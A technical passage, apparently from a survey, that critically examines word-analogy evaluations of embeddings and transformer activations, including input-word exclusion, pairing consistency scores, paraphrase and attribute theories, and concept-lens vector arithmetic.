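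One defence of the exclusion is that people do the same. Nobody who understands the question would answer "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to *king*", and Linzen accepts that a sensible person would probably rule out the three words. But he argues that building this step into the program makes it better at solving analogies while making its results weaker evidence about the vectors. If the offset alone led to $b^*$, there would be no need to remove $b$.

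The reply is right about what the score can show, but an unrestricted search is a strict test of whether offsets have anything in common. If all word vectors have length 1 and the two offsets are equally long, $b^*$ ranks above $b$ only when the cosine between the offsets is above 0.5. Offsets with a cosine of 0.4 would fail, even though unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero. The 93% is therefore evidence against the claim that a relation is one constant offset, but not against every weaker similarity between offsets. A tester can reasonably keep the exclusion as long as the baselines use it too.

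The right answer often ranks just below the input words. In Rogers and colleagues' unrestricted search, it was among the top three words 34.0% of the time. This is consistent with a useful offset, but also with the neighbour explanation, as in the three-dimensional example.

The defence also requires the answer to be a new word. Given "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?", a person would say *white*, which the rule forbids. Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the cosine similarity between the two answers, $a^*$ and $b^*$, but fell to 10.0% where that similarity was 0.9 or higher. They attribute the drop to questions like this one. The affected relations include colours, languages and animal shelters. For these, a tester has to either remove the questions whose answer repeats an input word or allow the repeated word.

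### How the rule produces a biased answer

The same restriction affected a well-known line of research on gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues put one result in the title of a 2016 paper: man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the standard code couldn't have returned *computer programmer*, because that word was in the question. They changed the code to allow the input words and repeated three familiar examples on vectors trained on Google News:

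| Question | 3CosAdd, inputs excluded | 3CosAdd, inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *man* : *doctor* :: *woman* : ? | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *he* : *doctor* :: *she* : ? | *nurse* | *doctor* |
| *man* : *computer programmer* :: *woman* : ? | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

3CosMul gave the same answers, which is unsurprising given the geometry. *Doctor* − *man* + *woman* differs from *doctor* only by the offset between *man* and *woman*, which is short if those two words have similar vectors. The resulting point is then still near *doctor*, and excluding *doctor* makes the search return another nearby word.

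Searching around *doctor* checks whether the gender words affect the answer. Only-b would be the wrong baseline for the question as phrased, because $b$ is *woman*. Finley and colleagues' baseline covers both words. Swapping *man* and *woman* is another useful control. If *nurse* came back for both genders, the result would show only that *nurse* is close to *doctor*.

Getting *doctor* from the unrestricted search doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias, though. The same search returns *king* for *woman* when the example is *man* and *king*, and it lowered 3CosAdd's accuracy on the Google questions from 0.74 to 0.21. A search that tends to return one of its inputs will make the vectors look unbiased for the same reason that it fails to find *queen*. Nissim and colleagues say that word vectors do contain human biases, but they object to using analogies to measure them.

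Nissim and colleagues found that other choices also changed the results. The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, a form of PairDirection with a limit on distance, searched only the 50,000 most frequent words. It returned *midwife* for the first question in the table, but without that vocabulary limit it returned *gynecologist*, the 51,839th most frequent word. Researchers had also skipped the top answer and reported a more striking one further down. When Nissim and colleagues repeated the analogies from two versions of a paper by Manzini and colleagues, one reported word ranked 7,172nd on average. Anyone using a retrieval test as evidence should fix the vocabulary in advance and report the first answer along with those ranked just below it.

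### Completions by people and language models

The tester can also compare the rival rules on completions written by people or language models. To do this, the tester represents the words with a separate set of vectors and checks which rule ranks those completions highest. This measures how well each rule predicts the responses, which may be incorrect.

In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) collected about 30 completions per question from 486 people in three experiments. They compared the parallelogram rule, which is 3CosAdd used to rank the whole vocabulary, with two simpler rules. The first ranks words by their similarity to $b$ alone. The second, an older proposal from psychology, picks words near $b$ if $a$ is closer to $a^*$ than to $b$, and words near $a^*$ otherwise.

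Similarity to $b$ fitted the full set of human responses slightly better than the parallelogram. Among responses that the two rules ranked differently, similarity gave the better rank to 53.9% in word2vec and 56.8% in GloVe. For the most frequent response to each question, the parallelogram fitted marginally better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Peterson and colleagues caution that people who feel rushed or confused may fall back on similarity, so these completions may not reveal how they judge relations.

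Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave 846 of these questions to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. People rated how well each completion preserved the relation, and five of the six models scored higher on average than the human respondents. This advantage came mainly from a long tail of weak human answers, so it largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers.

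All three rules fitted the models' completions better than people's. The parallelogram placed 86% of the models' completions in the top 0.1% of GloVe's vocabulary, against 78% of people's. For similarity to $b$, the figures were 89% and 84%. But the top 0.1% is about 2,200 words, and neither rule came close to predicting most completions exactly. The parallelogram's first choice matched only 6.3% of the models' completions.

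Which rule looks better also depends on the measure. Similarity to $b$ gives the better average rank for both people and models, but a few very bad misses dominate that average. For the models, 1% of completions account for 80% of the parallelogram's mean rank. The parallelogram retrieves more of the completions near the top of the list, and similarity overtakes it only at rank 33 for people and rank 80 for models.

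The ratings support the parallelogram more strongly. People tended to rate a model's completions higher when their offsets were more parallel to the example than those of the human completions. Greater similarity to $b$ predicted a smaller rating advantage for the model. So similarity helps predict which words appear as completions, while parallel offsets help predict which of those words people consider good analogies.

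Neither finding shows that a language model solves analogies by adding offsets. GloVe is a separate set of vectors, trained on counts of which words occur together, and the test uses only the words the model wrote. Any process that produced the same words, such as recalling them from a memorised list, would get the same fit. Human completions also fit the parallelogram in GloVe, and that doesn't show that people use GloVe vectors to solve analogies.

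Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on hidden states from every fourth layer of the four open models, presenting each word either alone or inside the analogy. They checked how well parallel offsets in those states predicted the human ratings. Offsets in GloVe predicted the ratings better than offsets in the models that had produced the answers. The standardised coefficient was 0.193 in GloVe. For isolated words in the models, it was 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the other three, and it was smaller still for words in context.

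These low coefficients don't show that the models lack the relations either. The analysis tested only the parallelogram arrangement, and used it to predict people's ratings rather than the models' answers. A model could connect countries to capitals through a linear map that rotates and stretches the country vectors. The offsets would then differ from pair to pair even though a single rule produced them all.

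## Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

Linzen's baselines do not show whether true pairs have more in common with each other than shuffled pairs of the same words do. Fournier and colleagues test this by comparing the offsets directly, without the nearest-neighbour search. Their argument for this method starts with some algebra.

### What the analogy score adds up

Let $o_a = a^* - a$ be the offset of the example pair and $o_b = b^* - b$ the offset of the pair to complete. 3CosAdd scores the answer by its cosine to $b + o_a$. If all word vectors have length 1, dividing by the lengths affects every candidate equally, so the ranking depends only on the dot product. Substituting $b^* = b + o_b$ splits it into three terms:

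$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^* \;=\; b\cdot b^* \;+\; o_a\cdot o_b \;+\; o_a\cdot b$$

The term $b\cdot b^*$ is the similarity between the query word and the answer, and $o_a\cdot o_b$ is the similarity between the two offsets. The term $o_a\cdot b$ doesn't contain the answer, so it is the same for every candidate and can't affect which one is chosen. Only $o_a\cdot o_b$ bears directly on the claim that a relation is a common offset, but the search ranks candidates by the sum of all three terms.

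In the three-dimensional example of the previous section, $b^*$ gets 0.80 from its similarity to $b$ and −0.12 from the offsets, for a total of 0.68. The distractor gets 0 and 0.60, so the right answer scores higher even though its offset does not match the example's. Fournier and colleagues calculated the same terms for BATS, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Similarity within the pair was large compared with the other terms. The average similarity between offsets was always positive, but almost always smaller than the similarity within the pair.

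The split also explains why an unrestricted search returns the query word. Putting $b$ in place of $b^*$ gives a score of $1 + o_a\cdot b$, so the answer beats the query word only if

$$o_a\cdot o_b \;>\; 1 - b\cdot b^*$$

For the answer to rank above the query word, the two offsets must agree closely enough to make up for the distance between the query word and the answer. When the offsets are equally long, their cosine must exceed 0.5, as in the previous section. The average cosine between word2vec offsets in BATS is about 0.3 for inflection and lower for the other types, so the query word usually ranks higher.

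Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, suggested a different reason. When she allowed the input words as answers, GloVe vectors returned one of them for 15–60% of the Google questions, and in 99% of those cases it was the query word. She concluded that the words of the example pair are often so close that their difference is almost zero. That may be true of pairs like *scream* and *screaming*, but Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are typically about as long as the word vectors. If word vectors have length 1, even a pair with a cosine of 0.5 has an offset of length 1. Adding the offset therefore gives a point well away from the query word, but no other word is closer to that point.

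When the input words were allowed as answers, word2vec's accuracy on the inflection questions fell from 68.6% to 9.9%. Its accuracy on the encyclopedic questions rose slightly, from 19.8% to 20.3%, as did that of three of the other five sets of vectors that Fournier and colleagues tested. Allowing the input words can raise accuracy only if one of them is sometimes the right answer, as in "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to *white*". Excluding them therefore makes some encyclopedic questions easier and others impossible, so the encyclopedic figures are poor evidence of how well the offsets work unaided.

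### Concentration and consistency

The obvious alternative to a search is to calculate how parallel the offsets of a relation are. Fournier and colleagues scale each offset to length 1 and average the cosines over all pairs of offsets. For $N$ word pairs, this gives the offset concentration score:

$$\text{OCS} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(o_i,\,o_j)$$

A high score proves little by itself, because wrongly matched pairs can score even higher than true ones. Suppose two countries are at (0,0) and (0,1), and their capitals are at (5,1) and (5,0) respectively. The offsets from each country to its capital are (5,1) and (5,−1), and their cosine is 24/26, or about 0.92. If we match each country with the other's capital, both offsets become (5,0) and their cosine rises to 1.00.

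The high cosine comes from the gap of 5 between the countries and the capitals. Widening the gap to 50 raises the cosine of the true offsets to 0.999 without changing which capital belongs to which country. Swapping the capitals at the original gap of 5, so that each country is directly opposite its own capital, gives the true offsets a cosine of 1.00 and the mismatched ones 0.92. The two arrangements contain the same four points, and only a comparison with mismatched pairs distinguishes them.

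The pairing consistency score makes this comparison for a whole relation:

1. Calculate the cosine between every two true offsets. For 50 word pairs, there are 1,225 such cosines.
2. Keep the query words in place and shuffle the answers among them, avoiding true pairs. Calculate the same cosines for the shuffled offsets.
3. Measure how well a cutoff on the cosine could separate the true set from the shuffled one.
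4. Repeat with 50 different shuffles and average the results.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, measures how well the true cosines separate from the shuffled ones. The curve plots the share of true cosines above a cutoff against the share of shuffled cosines above it, as the cutoff moves from high to low. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly drawn true cosine is higher than a randomly drawn shuffled one. It is 1 if every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable, and below 0.5 if the true offsets are less parallel than the shuffled ones. The first arrangement of the four points has an AUC of 0, and the second has an AUC of 1.

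### Results for word vectors

Fournier and colleagues calculated both scores for the real BATS relations and for several artificial sets with no consistent pairing. The table gives the averages for word2vec:

| | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, real pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Concentration, real pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
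| Concentration, answers shuffled | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Concentration, mismatched categories | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Concentration, random query words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |

All the artificial sets had a consistency of about 0.5, as expected. The real sets were above 0.5 for every type of relation, so the 2013 claim is not simply an artefact of the search. But the evidence is strong only for word forms. For encyclopedic relations, a cosine from true pairs is higher than one from shuffled pairs 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

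The encyclopedic offsets are still more concentrated than the derivational ones. Shuffling the answers preserves 86% of the concentration for encyclopedic relations but only 38% for inflection. Pairing the query words of one encyclopedic relation with the answers of another, such as countries with animal sounds, gives 0.260, compared with 0.198 for the real pairs. Pairing random words with the real answers gives 0.204. Most of the agreement between encyclopedic offsets therefore comes from where the words of each class lie.

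Retrieval accuracy follows concentration here. Word2vec's accuracy is 19.8% on encyclopedic questions and 15.8% on derivational ones, although its derivational pairs are more consistent. Accuracy and consistency can also rank sets of vectors differently. Numberbatch, which draws on a knowledge graph as well as text, is less accurate than word2vec on inflection questions (36.0% against 68.6%) but more consistent (0.924 against 0.851). Its encyclopedic consistency is also higher than word2vec's, at 0.674, although its accuracy on those questions is only 5.6%.

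*On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) instead estimates how much information the example pair adds to the search. It also finds that the example pair matters much less than the closeness of the words, even where the vectors capture a regularity. Its estimate for inflection is the second highest among the BATS types, which fits the high consistency of inflection.

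Each average covers ten relations, so the encyclopedic average of 0.559 doesn't show that the country-capital relation has low consistency. That relation gained far more over the neighbour baselines than most others did, and it may well score above the average.

The consistency score also says nothing about how large the difference is. With the gap of 50, the true and shuffled cosines in the invented example differ by less than 0.001, but the score is still 0 or 1. It is best to report concentration for both true and shuffled pairs next to it. Some studies instead give the mean cosine between each offset and their average direction, which always looks more impressive. Fournier and colleagues show that this figure equals

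$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\text{OCS}}$$

When the offsets of 50 pairs are scaled to length 1, their mean has length 0.14 if the concentration (the average cosine between two different offsets) is zero. The length rises to 0.46 at a concentration of 0.198, but shuffled pairs with a concentration of 0.170 still reach 0.43.

A high score also doesn't identify the relation. Pairs become more consistent when each answer shares with its query word whatever sets that word apart from others of its class. Fournier and colleagues found that the types of relation with closer pairs also had higher consistency. If every French city has something French in its vector, a list that pairs each country with its second city could pass the test as well as a list of capitals. Shuffling rules out the answer-class explanation, but separating capital-of from largest-city still requires countries like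 Australia, where the capital isn't the largest city.

### Schluter's objections

Schluter doubts that consistent pairing should be expected. Training on context tends to place *Dane*, *Frenchman* and *Spaniard* near one another in word2vec, and likewise *Danish*, *French* and *Spanish*. She sees no reason why the position of *Dane* relative to *Danish* should match that of *Frenchman* relative to *French*. Shuffling the vectors for *Dane*, *Frenchman* and *Spaniard* among those three words would break the analogies but leave the average similarity within the group unchanged. She concludes that analogies arise more or less by chance unless the training method is designed to produce them.

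The shuffling argument is right about tests of similarity, which can't detect whether the pairing is correct. It is less convincing about training. Word2vec is trained to predict the words around each individual word, and *Dane* presumably occurs near *Copenhagen* more often than *Frenchman* does. Swapping the vectors for *Dane* and *Frenchman* would preserve the average similarity but make those predictions worse. The consistency of 0.851 for inflection is hard to attribute to chance, though the 0.539 for lexicographic relations is more compatible with her view.

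Schluter also objects to scaling all vectors to length 1 before testing, which discards any information their lengths carry. Without scaling, the accuracy of the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, whose average length is about 5, fell from 71.9% to 65.3% on the Google questions, and that of the 50-dimensional vectors fell from 46.2% to 20.6%. She concludes that much of the reported success comes from the scaling. But the drop is modest for the 300-dimensional vectors, and they did better unscaled (25.9% against 19.4%) when she allowed the input words as answers. Scaling changes what a test measures, so researchers need to report it.

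Her last objection concerns the plots that often accompany analogy results, in which parallel lines connect countries to their capitals. Researchers usually make them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and plot the points along the first two. If they apply PCA to the whole vocabulary, those two directions may have nothing to do with the relation, and parallel offsets may not look parallel. If they apply it only to the countries and capitals, the largest variation is likely to be the gap between the two groups. Every line then crosses that gap, so the lines look roughly parallel even if countries are paired with the wrong capitals.

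The problem can arise without PCA. With the four invented points, the lines joining mismatched pairs are more parallel than those joining true pairs. A simple control is to redraw the plot with shuffled answers. If a reader can't tell which version has the true pairs, the plot is evidence only of two clusters.

### The paraphrase theory

Consistent offsets for word forms still need an explanation, since nothing in word2vec's training asks for them. Most theories start from pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

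$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive for words that occur together more often than chance and negative for words that do so less often. Levy and Goldberg showed in a 2014 paper that word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximate PMI. If the PMI values of four words form a parallelogram, their vectors should come close to forming one too.

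Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, presents a theory of why they would, which he and Hospedales had published in 2019. It rests on paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to surround them. Take the places in a text where *king* and *woman* occur together. For any nearby word $c$,

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid king, woman)}{p(c)} = \text{PMI}(king,c) + \text{PMI}(woman,c) + \text{correction}$$

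The correction is zero if *king* and *woman* occur independently, both in general and near $c$. The same equation holds for *man* and *queen*. If the two pairs paraphrase each other, the left-hand sides of their equations are equal, so, after rearranging, the PMI of *queen* equals the PMI of *king* minus that of *man* plus that of *woman*, apart from the corrections.

The algebra holds for any four words because whatever doesn't fit goes into the error terms, so the theory explains analogies only if the paraphrase error is small for true ones. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, checked this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word sets that the theory requires for BATS occurred together within a window of five words. Vectors trained on the same text with the same window still performed about as well as usual on BATS.

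For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar took one half of an analogy, such as *king* and *woman*, and ranked about 100 million other word pairs by how well they paraphrased it. If paraphrase explained the analogy, *man* and *queen* would rank near the top. For nearly every relation, the average rank of the true counterpart was in the millions.

Allen and Hospedales had anticipated the missing counts and limited their analysis to windows large enough to avoid them. The ranks also depend on counts of three words occurring together within a span of five, which are sparse and therefore noisy. But word2vec learns its regularities from the same small windows, so whatever produces the offsets can't require *king* and *woman* to appear side by side.

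### Whether paired words need to meet

A simpler idea is that the vectors encode capital-of because the training text has sentences that mention a country with its capital. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested this by removing, for each relation, every sentence that contained both words of a known pair and then training word2vec from scratch. In another version, they replaced each removed sentence with two new ones, each containing one of the words, to keep the words about as frequent as before.

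With replacement, average accuracy on semantic relations fell from 51.9% to 43.9% in the Google set and from 18.3% to 16.4% in BATS. Chiang and colleagues conclude that vectors don't get their regularities mainly from examples of the relation. The averages support this, but capitals depended on the examples more than most relations did. Accuracy on world capitals fell by about a third, from 49.4% to 32.7%, although the deletion removed only about 79,000 of more than 100 million sentences.

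Given *Australia* and *Canberra* as the example, the vectors trained without replacement returned *Barcelona* first for *Spain*, then *Valencia*, with *Madrid* in fifth place. Chiang and colleagues regard this as a minor error because *Madrid* is still nearby, but all the top answers could be Spanish cities without the vectors containing anything about capitals. A test of capital-of has to measure whether the vectors rank *Madrid* above other Spanish cities such as *Barcelona*.

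They also show PCA plots of countries and capitals before and after the deletion, and take the similarity of the plots as a sign that the relation survived. By Schluter's argument, the plots would look much the same if only the two clusters had survived. Their accuracy figures come from the usual search with the input words excluded, so similarity within the pairs may account for some of the remaining accuracy. Calculating pairing consistency before and after the deletion would show more clearly whether the relation survived.

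### Theories since 2025

Recent theories explain how a vector could encode a relation learned from words outside the pair. Word vectors have a few hundred dimensions, far too few to reproduce the whole table of PMI values. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) showed that a close approximation of word2vec learns the strongest patterns in a table of co-occurrences one at a time, until it runs out of dimensions. These patterns are the table's top eigenvectors. A pattern is strong if it affects many words, so a single pair has little effect on what the model learns.

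Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, add an account of where such patterns come from. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and assume that each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others. The chance that two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each attribute contributes its own part to the PMI. In the simplest version, the vectors have one coordinate per attribute:

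$$king=(r,g)\quad man=(-r,g)\quad woman=(-r,-g)\quad queen=(r,-g)$$

Here $r$ and $g$ are the strengths of the royal and gender attributes. *King* − *man* + *woman* equals $(r,-g)$, which is exactly the vector for *queen*.

This explains why the logarithm matters. Without it, products of attributes add extra patterns, which distort the parallelogram as the vectors gain dimensions. On Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues likewise found that vectors built from the logarithm gave better analogies than those built from raw ratios. It also explains why deleting the pairs does little damage. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the table. Deleting every pair that differs only in gender changes 256 of those entries. The others still show that *queen* tends to occur with female words and *king* with male ones.

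The theory fits some relations better than others. When two words differ in only one attribute, it predicts identical offsets and therefore a consistency of 1. A verb and its past tense nearly meet this condition, and inflection scores 0.851. A country and its capital differ in many ways that vary from pair to pair, and encyclopedic relations average 0.559. The theory also predicts almost no loss from deleting pairs when the vocabulary is large, but Chiang and colleagues found a drop for capitals. Korchinski and colleagues tested their predictions by retrieval accuracy, so their experiments don't show how much of the success comes from consistent pairing. They acknowledge that the model doesn't cover hierarchical attributes or words with several meanings.

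*Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) shows that parallelograms follow from compression alone in a small idealised case. If four people cover every combination of writer or not and published or not, the most compact vectors from which both facts can be read exactly must form a parallelogram. Trained vectors are inexact, so the paper leaves the explanation of their analogies to co-occurrence. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives a theory of how the cosine between vector offsets changes during training and from layer to layer. That cosine is closer than retrieval accuracy to what Fournier and colleagues measure.

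Yes-or-no attributes can't describe a relation such as the one between a month and the next. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that this pattern arranges the months in a circle in word vectors, and they find similar circles inside large language models. The circle remains in word vectors even after they delete all co-occurrences between months, because words like *ski* still separate December from August.

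If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. The average cosine between the twelve steps is −0.09, and their pairing consistency would be close to 0.5. Neither score would reveal the relation, although a rotation of 30 degrees takes every month to the next.

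## Applying offset tests to transformer activations

Word vectors can be added and subtracted as soon as training ends, but a transformer has many hidden states for a word like *Athens*, so the tester must first choose which one to use. That choice can make the vectors for different words more or less similar for reasons unrelated to the relation being tested.

### Layer, token and prompt

In the first layers, a hidden state is still close to the token's fixed vector, so words may be neighbours because of their spelling or grammar. In the last layers, the state is becoming a prediction of the next token, so words may be neighbours because similar text tends to follow them. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) therefore measures accuracy at each layer. The tester should choose the layer, like other settings, using pairs not used in the test, and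 run the neighbour baselines at every layer, since their scores may also vary with depth.

For words that span several tokens, we must also choose which token's state to use. Llama-2-7b, the model Feucht and colleagues use, reads from left to right, so the state at a word's first token can't reflect the rest of the word. *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) gives the example of *patrolling*, which splits into *pat* and *rolling*. If the preceding text is the same, all words that begin with the token *pat* have identical states at that token, so the cosine similarity between any two of those states is 1.

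When a word is split into several tokens, the usual correction is to read the last token's state, but this can also create neighbours. If *coding* and *dancing* both ended in the token *ing*, that token alone might make their states similar. Averaging over all of a word's tokens doesn't remove the problem, because two forms that share a token will share part of the average. Reporting single-token words separately from split ones is safer.

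A word on its own may also be ambiguous. For example, few readers who saw only the word *real* would think of the Brazilian currency. Feucht and colleagues put the same phrase before every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" for countries and capitals. Without a phrase, accuracy was much lower on currencies but slightly higher on common capitals.

The phrase placed before each word has to be the same for every word, or words that happen to share a phrase will become neighbours. It also should not hint at the relation. For currencies, the phrase was "You will have to pay in", which precedes *Algeria* as well as *dinar*. By the end of "You will have to pay in Algeria", the model's activations may already strongly represent the dinar. Repeating the test with a neutral phrase would show how much of the score depends on that hint.

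### Dimensions that dominate the cosine

A few entries of a hidden state can be so large that they mostly determine its cosine with any other state. Suppose each word's state is the sum of a shared component of length 3 and a word-specific component of length 1, with all these components at right angles to each other. Any two words then have a cosine of 0.9, so a cosine of 0.9 between *France* and *Paris* would not be evidence that they are related.

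Subtraction removes the shared component, so that component doesn't affect the cosine between two offsets. It also has little effect on a retrieval test, since it adds the same amount to every candidate's dot product. Large entries that vary between words distort the results more. If one such entry reflected how common a word is, for example, the search would favour words about as common as the query word, and one of those words could rank above the right answer.

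To correct for both problems, the tester can subtract the average state from every state and divide each entry by its standard deviation. The averages should come from a broad sample of words, because an average over the test words alone would depend on which classes they belong to.

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much subtraction can change cosine similarity. They built vectors for 18 water words, such as *snow* and *boiling water*, from the states of Gemma-2-2b. At layer 10, the average cosine was 0.71 between two of these vectors but only 0.16 between differences of the vectors. Part of the 0.71 is real similarity, since all the words concern water, but that similarity doesn't help distinguish *snow* from *steam*.

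### Arithmetic in concept and token subspaces

Feucht and colleagues suspected that raw hidden states do poorly on analogies because they contain much besides a word's meaning, such as its spelling and first letter. They looked for a transformation that would keep the meaning and discard the rest, and found one in the model's attention heads.

Two matrices determine what an attention head copies from one position to another. $V$ reads from the state at the first position, and $O$ writes the result at the second. Multiplying a state by $OV$ therefore extracts what the head would copy from it.

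In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) had already identified attention heads that copy whole words. They gave the model a string of random tokens followed by a name or word such as *waxwing*, then the same random tokens again, so that *waxwing* should come next. In a second prompt, they replaced the first half with other tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the first prompt and inserted it while the model processed the second.

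If the head copies only the next token, this should make the first piece of *waxwing* more likely. If it carries the whole word, it should also make the second piece more likely, one step further ahead. Feucht and colleagues ranked the heads by this second effect and called the highest-ranked ones concept induction heads. They ranked token induction heads by how much each raised the probability of the next random token. Disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at copying verbatim. Disabling the token heads stopped it from copying nonsense.

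For the analogy test, they added up the matrices of the 80 highest-ranked concept heads:

$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

This sum is the concept lens, and the same sum over token heads is the token lens. The test multiplies every state by the lens $L$ and then computes $La^* - La + Lb$. The heads were selected using the copying task, not countries and capitals, so a high score can't come from fitting the lens to those pairs.

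With the concept lens, calculations such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* gave the right capital 80% of the time, compared with 47% for raw states. The model was about as accurate when Feucht and colleagues gave it five examples and asked for the answer. For verb pairs such as *code* and *coding*, the token lens raised accuracy from around 30% to around 80%.

These scores aren't comparable with those for word vectors. Feucht and colleagues searched only the words in the task, which made the search easier. For the 23 common capitals, that left 46 candidates, whereas Levy and Goldberg searched 189,533 words. But the search was also harder, because it evidently allowed the input words as answers. Feucht and colleagues don't mention excluding them, and they report that wrong answers were often input words.

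The 80% score is more impressive because the search was allowed to return the input words. The nearest word to *China* is *China* itself, so a search that ignored the offset would score zero. But the candidate list contains only one city for most countries. A hidden state that combined "Chinese" with "city" would be enough to find *Beijing*, because Shanghai isn't on the list. The test therefore can't distinguish the capital-of relation from a looser link between a country and its best-known city.

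Feucht and colleagues compared the lenses with chance, with each other and with the sum of all the model's heads. The concept lens did better on most tasks about meaning and the token lens on most tasks about word form, so the kind of information each keeps affects the results. But none of these comparisons includes a search around *China* alone with the inputs excluded, or around *China* + *Athens*. These baselines matter because a lens can move words closer together. If it removes spelling information, *Beijing* may move closer to *China*, which would raise the baseline along with the score. Shuffling the capitals would then test whether the lens also improves pairing consistency.

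The term "subspace" is also slightly loose, because projecting onto a proper subspace discards some directions entirely, while the concept lens has full rank, as Feucht acknowledges. Accuracy held up when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest of its 4,096 directions, using the layer that worked best for raw states. So the tasks need relatively few directions, although removing the others doesn't improve the results. All these experiments used Llama-2-7b, so it is unclear how well the results generalise to other models.

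### Additions in the model's own computation

Feucht and colleagues do the arithmetic outside the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, had earlier looked for a similar addition inside a model. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which computes a vector from the current state and adds it to that state. The network's output is therefore an offset, so we can test whether the same offset works for other words.

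Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium a solved example about a capital, asked for the capital of Poland, and converted the last token's state into a word at each layer. From layer 15 to layer 18, the top word was *Poland*. At layer 19, the feed-forward network added its output and the top word became *Warsaw*. They then inserted that output into a meaningless prompt that repeated "table mug free China". The model ranked *Beijing* first, though the prompt contained no request for a capital.

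The results were weaker across the full set of countries. When the saved vector replaced the feed-forward outputs in the last layers, the correct capital's typical rank rose from about 10th to 3rd, and the capital ranked first 21.3% of the time. The correct answer ranked first 53.5% of the time for capitalising a word and 7.8% of the time for past tenses. The vector had no real effect for about 37% of the countries. GPT-J gave similar results for capitalisation but weaker ones for the other two tasks.

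Some of the failures occurred because the tokenizer splits the capitalised word. *Purple* consists of the tokens *Pur* and *ple*, so a vector for capitalising has to turn *purple* into *Pur*, which also begins many other words. Merullo and colleagues tested the vector on 100 words whose capitalised form is one token and 100 whose capitalised form is split, and it worked less well on the split words.

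The saved vector can't simply contain the answer *Warsaw*, or it would have produced *Warsaw* for China. It might still be less specific than "capital of". A vector that promoted cities in general would also raise *Beijing*, because the model strongly associates Beijing with China. Merullo and colleagues also tried American states, whose capitals are often not their largest cities, and the capital's typical rank rose from about 17th to 4th. Comparing *Springfield* with *Chicago* for Illinois would show whether the vector raises capitals more than other cities.

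They found no sign of this two-stage process, in which the query word appears first and the answer later, for three relations in which many words share an answer, such as country and language. It was also mostly absent for noun plurals, which are one-to-one. The process is therefore one way the model recalls some relations, and its absence doesn't show that the model doesn't encode a relation. In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a theory of how training could produce such vector additions.

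Feucht and colleagues speculate that these saved vectors may be the same as the offset *Athens* − *Greece* after the concept lens is applied. One could test this by computing both in one model, measuring their cosine similarity, and then inserting the transformed offset in place of the saved vector.

### A linear condition on pairs

Related pairs may follow a linear rule without having parallel offsets. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measure how closely such a rule fits each relation in their extended version of BATS. They join the vectors of a pair, $e_1$ and $e_2$, into one long vector and look for a matrix $M$ that satisfies

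$$M\begin{pmatrix} e_1\\ e_2\end{pmatrix}=0 \;\text{ for related pairs,}\qquad \left\|M\begin{pmatrix} e_1\\ e_2\end{pmatrix}\right\|^2\ge 1 \;\text{ for unrelated pairs.}$$

The second condition is strict, while the first can hold approximately. The error is the average squared length of the result over the related pairs, for the best matrix found. The unrelated pairs are essential because without them a matrix of zeros would fit every relation perfectly.

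They applied this to GloVe and to the final layers of RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two transformers that read text in both directions:

| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivational | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.470 | 0.469 | 0.455 |
| Lexicographic | 0.920 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

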